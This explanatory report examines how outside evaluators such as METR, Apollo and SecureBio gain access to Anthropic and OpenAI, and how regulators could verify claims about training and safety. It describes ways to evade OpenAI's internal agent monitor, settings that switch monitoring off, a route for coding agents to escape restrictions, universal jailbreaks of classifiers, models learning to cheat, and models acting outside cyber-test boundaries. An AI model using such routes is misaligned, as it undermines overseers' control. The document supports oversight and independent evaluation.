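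Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other developers, though it generally tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. The access is still unusually broad, and METR appears to have received most of what Anthropic promised.

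Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve what new evaluators publish while they learn how its models work.

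| Arrangement | What the evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic: six people | Most systems that Anthropic's risk teams use | Their own findings, with narrow redactions that they can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI: two people for three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary that OpenAI could redact |
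| Apollo at OpenAI: six people for four months | Agreed models and records, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, with limits on the supporting evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". thezvi notes that the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI may also approve the individual members of some teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

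Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how such limits work. Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for working against their developer, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried to during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

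Goodfire, which analyses how models work internally, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This may improve safety, but it is more like consulting than inspection.

### What METR and Redwood found at OpenAI

The July and August exercise shows how much outsiders can find in a short visit. One researcher from each group tried to get around the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Besides the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of actions, they found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. They also found a way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their restrictions and do anything the person running them was allowed to do.

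Researchers estimated that OpenAI's system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, leaving 6% to 25% outside the system, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Even with deep access, the researchers could not narrow this range.

The external evaluators of OpenAI's monitoring system looked for actions that agents could take in principle, so the flaws they found don't prove that any agent had used them. Outsiders also have to take much of the account on trust, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

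The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had similar limits. OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on its premises and later invited them back twice. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of their report and removed non-public information, though the investigators said their main conclusions were unchanged. Wijk and colleagues state in the report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. This is believable because the published findings are embarrassing for OpenAI, but readers cannot check it.

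### Who can be independent

Anthropic names four requirements for outside evaluators: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that independence includes both financial and operational independence. The agreement with SecureBio falls short on freedom to publish, and the one with Accenture on independence.

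Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). Accenture already had a large commercial stake in Anthropic's success. The two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture professionals would be trained on Claude. More than 200 researchers and other experts have signed an open letter calling for independent evaluations, wide access and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide reports that evaluators want a ban on doing other significant business with the companies they assess.

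METR is in a better position because the companies don't pay it for this work. But it still depends on them for access, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse access for the next. METR disclosed in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text.

Trade secrets make the dispute hard to settle, because the same fact can be commercially valuable and relevant to safety. For example, the way a company scores a model's attempts in reinforcement learning may be both a secret that competitors want and the reason the model learned to cheat. METR has proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions and limits on access. A law could make these terms standard. It could also let a public official with security clearance read the full report and overrule unjustified redactions, so that neither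 the company nor the evaluator would have the final say.

### The regulators' staff and powers

Governments have far too few people to watch every company closely. The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the three main Western bodies, since it can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but they also handled research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act.

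The UK AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff, but it had no legal right to enter a company. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has relied mainly on agreements with developers. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The federal review of models before release may have given American officials more influence, but this is hard to judge because the review's framework is secret.

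These bodies can do useful technical work when companies cooperate. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American bodies non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Government testers found several ways to get around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

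Keeping up with the number of models is harder. By the end of 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models in about two years, or roughly one every three and a half weeks. In the three weeks to 18 November 2026, Anthropic and Google alone released or previewed five models. An agency that supervised development would also have to consider saved versions, reinforcement learning runs and internal models the public never sees.

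METR has stationed six people at Anthropic. Doing the same at five frontier companies would take 30 inspectors. If CAISI had only its predecessor's $10 million, it could spend about $333,000 on each inspector, including salary, computing and office costs, with nothing left for other work. Even six per company may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a small team would spend most of its time trying to keep up with internal documents. Krell has an interest in the subject because his company sells security services, but the Hugging Face investigators also had more material than they could read.

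METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months before August 2026, seven times the American appropriation. A donor-funded nonprofit may therefore be better placed than the US government to hire specialists, but it can enter a company only by invitation. A levy on the industry could give the government agency more money for hiring. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue would raise about $46 million a year at the company's second-quarter rate of sales. The agency would still need time to recruit, and it would have to concentrate on the riskiest runs and select others to check at random.

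### The risks of letting inspectors in

Every additional person with access to an unreleased model could leak information or have a password stolen. METR reported two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a group with deep access to several frontier companies is an obvious target.

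Testing can also put third parties at risk. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted outside the boundaries of cyber evaluations. A law that required more outside testing but not secure test environments could therefore cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

During the summer review, OpenAI accompanied the two researchers on site and made them use its own devices, which never left the premises. The METR team assigned to Anthropic works separately from METR colleagues who deal with the company on other projects. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. These measures reduce the risk of leaks, but employees may be less frank when a company escort is listening, and an evaluator confined to one company cannot easily compare its practices with another's.

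A reasonable compromise would keep source code and model parameters on the company's premises but let inspectors interview staff alone. Reports on security flaws could stay confidential until the company had fixed the flaws, with a time limit so that it couldn't delay publication indefinitely. Software researchers commonly allow 90 days. The OpenAI summary appeared 72 days after the review ended, so a 90-day limit would have been workable.

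### What chips, buildings and electricity reveal

A regulator can learn some things without entering a company. Large data centres need land, building permits, power connections and cooling equipment, much of which appears in public records or satellite images. A few suppliers make most advanced chips, and their sales records can show who bought them. From this information, an analyst can estimate how much training a site could do:

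training capacity = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts and each chip, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts. The site could run about 71,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 40 days. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so an analyst who guessed the wrong type of chip could badly misestimate the site's computing capacity.

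The estimate also doesn't show what the chips are doing. Pretraining tends to draw fairly steady power for weeks, while demand from customers rises and falls during the day. Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which looks like ordinary use. A company can also split a run between sites. Training the student model from the earlier example would occupy the whole data centre for less than 18 hours, or 1% of its chips for 73 days, and nobody could recognise either from an electricity bill.

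Records from the chips themselves could reveal more. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system that would work roughly as follows:

1. Chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model parameters in their memory.
2. The developer keeps a detailed record of its training runs.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and compare their fingerprints with the developer's records.
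4. They repeat small parts of the declared training to check that it would have produced those parameters.

If a secret run used 1% of the chips, and each of them kept a usable record, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

This could deter a company from hiding a run at a known site, but it would need secure hardware that the developer couldn't alter and an accurate list of chip locations. The proposed Chip Security Act, which thezvi notes that Amodei supports, concerns the location of exported chips, which doesn't reveal what they compute. Remote checks can direct inspectors to a site but cannot replace them, because no physical signal can show whether a model is deceptive, whether its monitors work, or whether the company respects a waiting period.

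The table sets out the main claims that a regulator might need to verify.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Is it obtainable today? |
|---|---|---|
| A company has enough computing for a frontier run | Chip sales, building records and power use | Largely, as an estimate |
| A run stayed below a compute threshold | Training logs and records of chip use | Only from the company; the EU can demand documents |
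| A small model did not learn from a much larger one | A family record and training data | Only with internal access |
| The company is using the version that evaluators tested | Matching hashes | Technically easy, if the company cooperates |
| A model lacks a dangerous ability | Independent tests without safeguards and with good tools | Partly; failure to find an ability doesn't prove its absence |
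| A model behaves as well at work as in tests | Logs of real use and the original reasoning | Partly, where companies grant access |
| Monitors cover internal agents | Traffic records and attempts to evade the monitors | Partly; a pilot at OpenAI produced a wide estimate |
| A company has repaired known security flaws | A second outside test | Possible, but METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs by 22 October |
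| A company follows its own safety rules | Decision records and private interviews | METR can report on Anthropic's practices; OpenAI's November assessments don't cover this |
| A company is observing a waiting period | Logs of who used the model and for what | Only with continuous internal access |
| No company is conducting a secret run | A complete list of chips and tamper-proof records from them | No |
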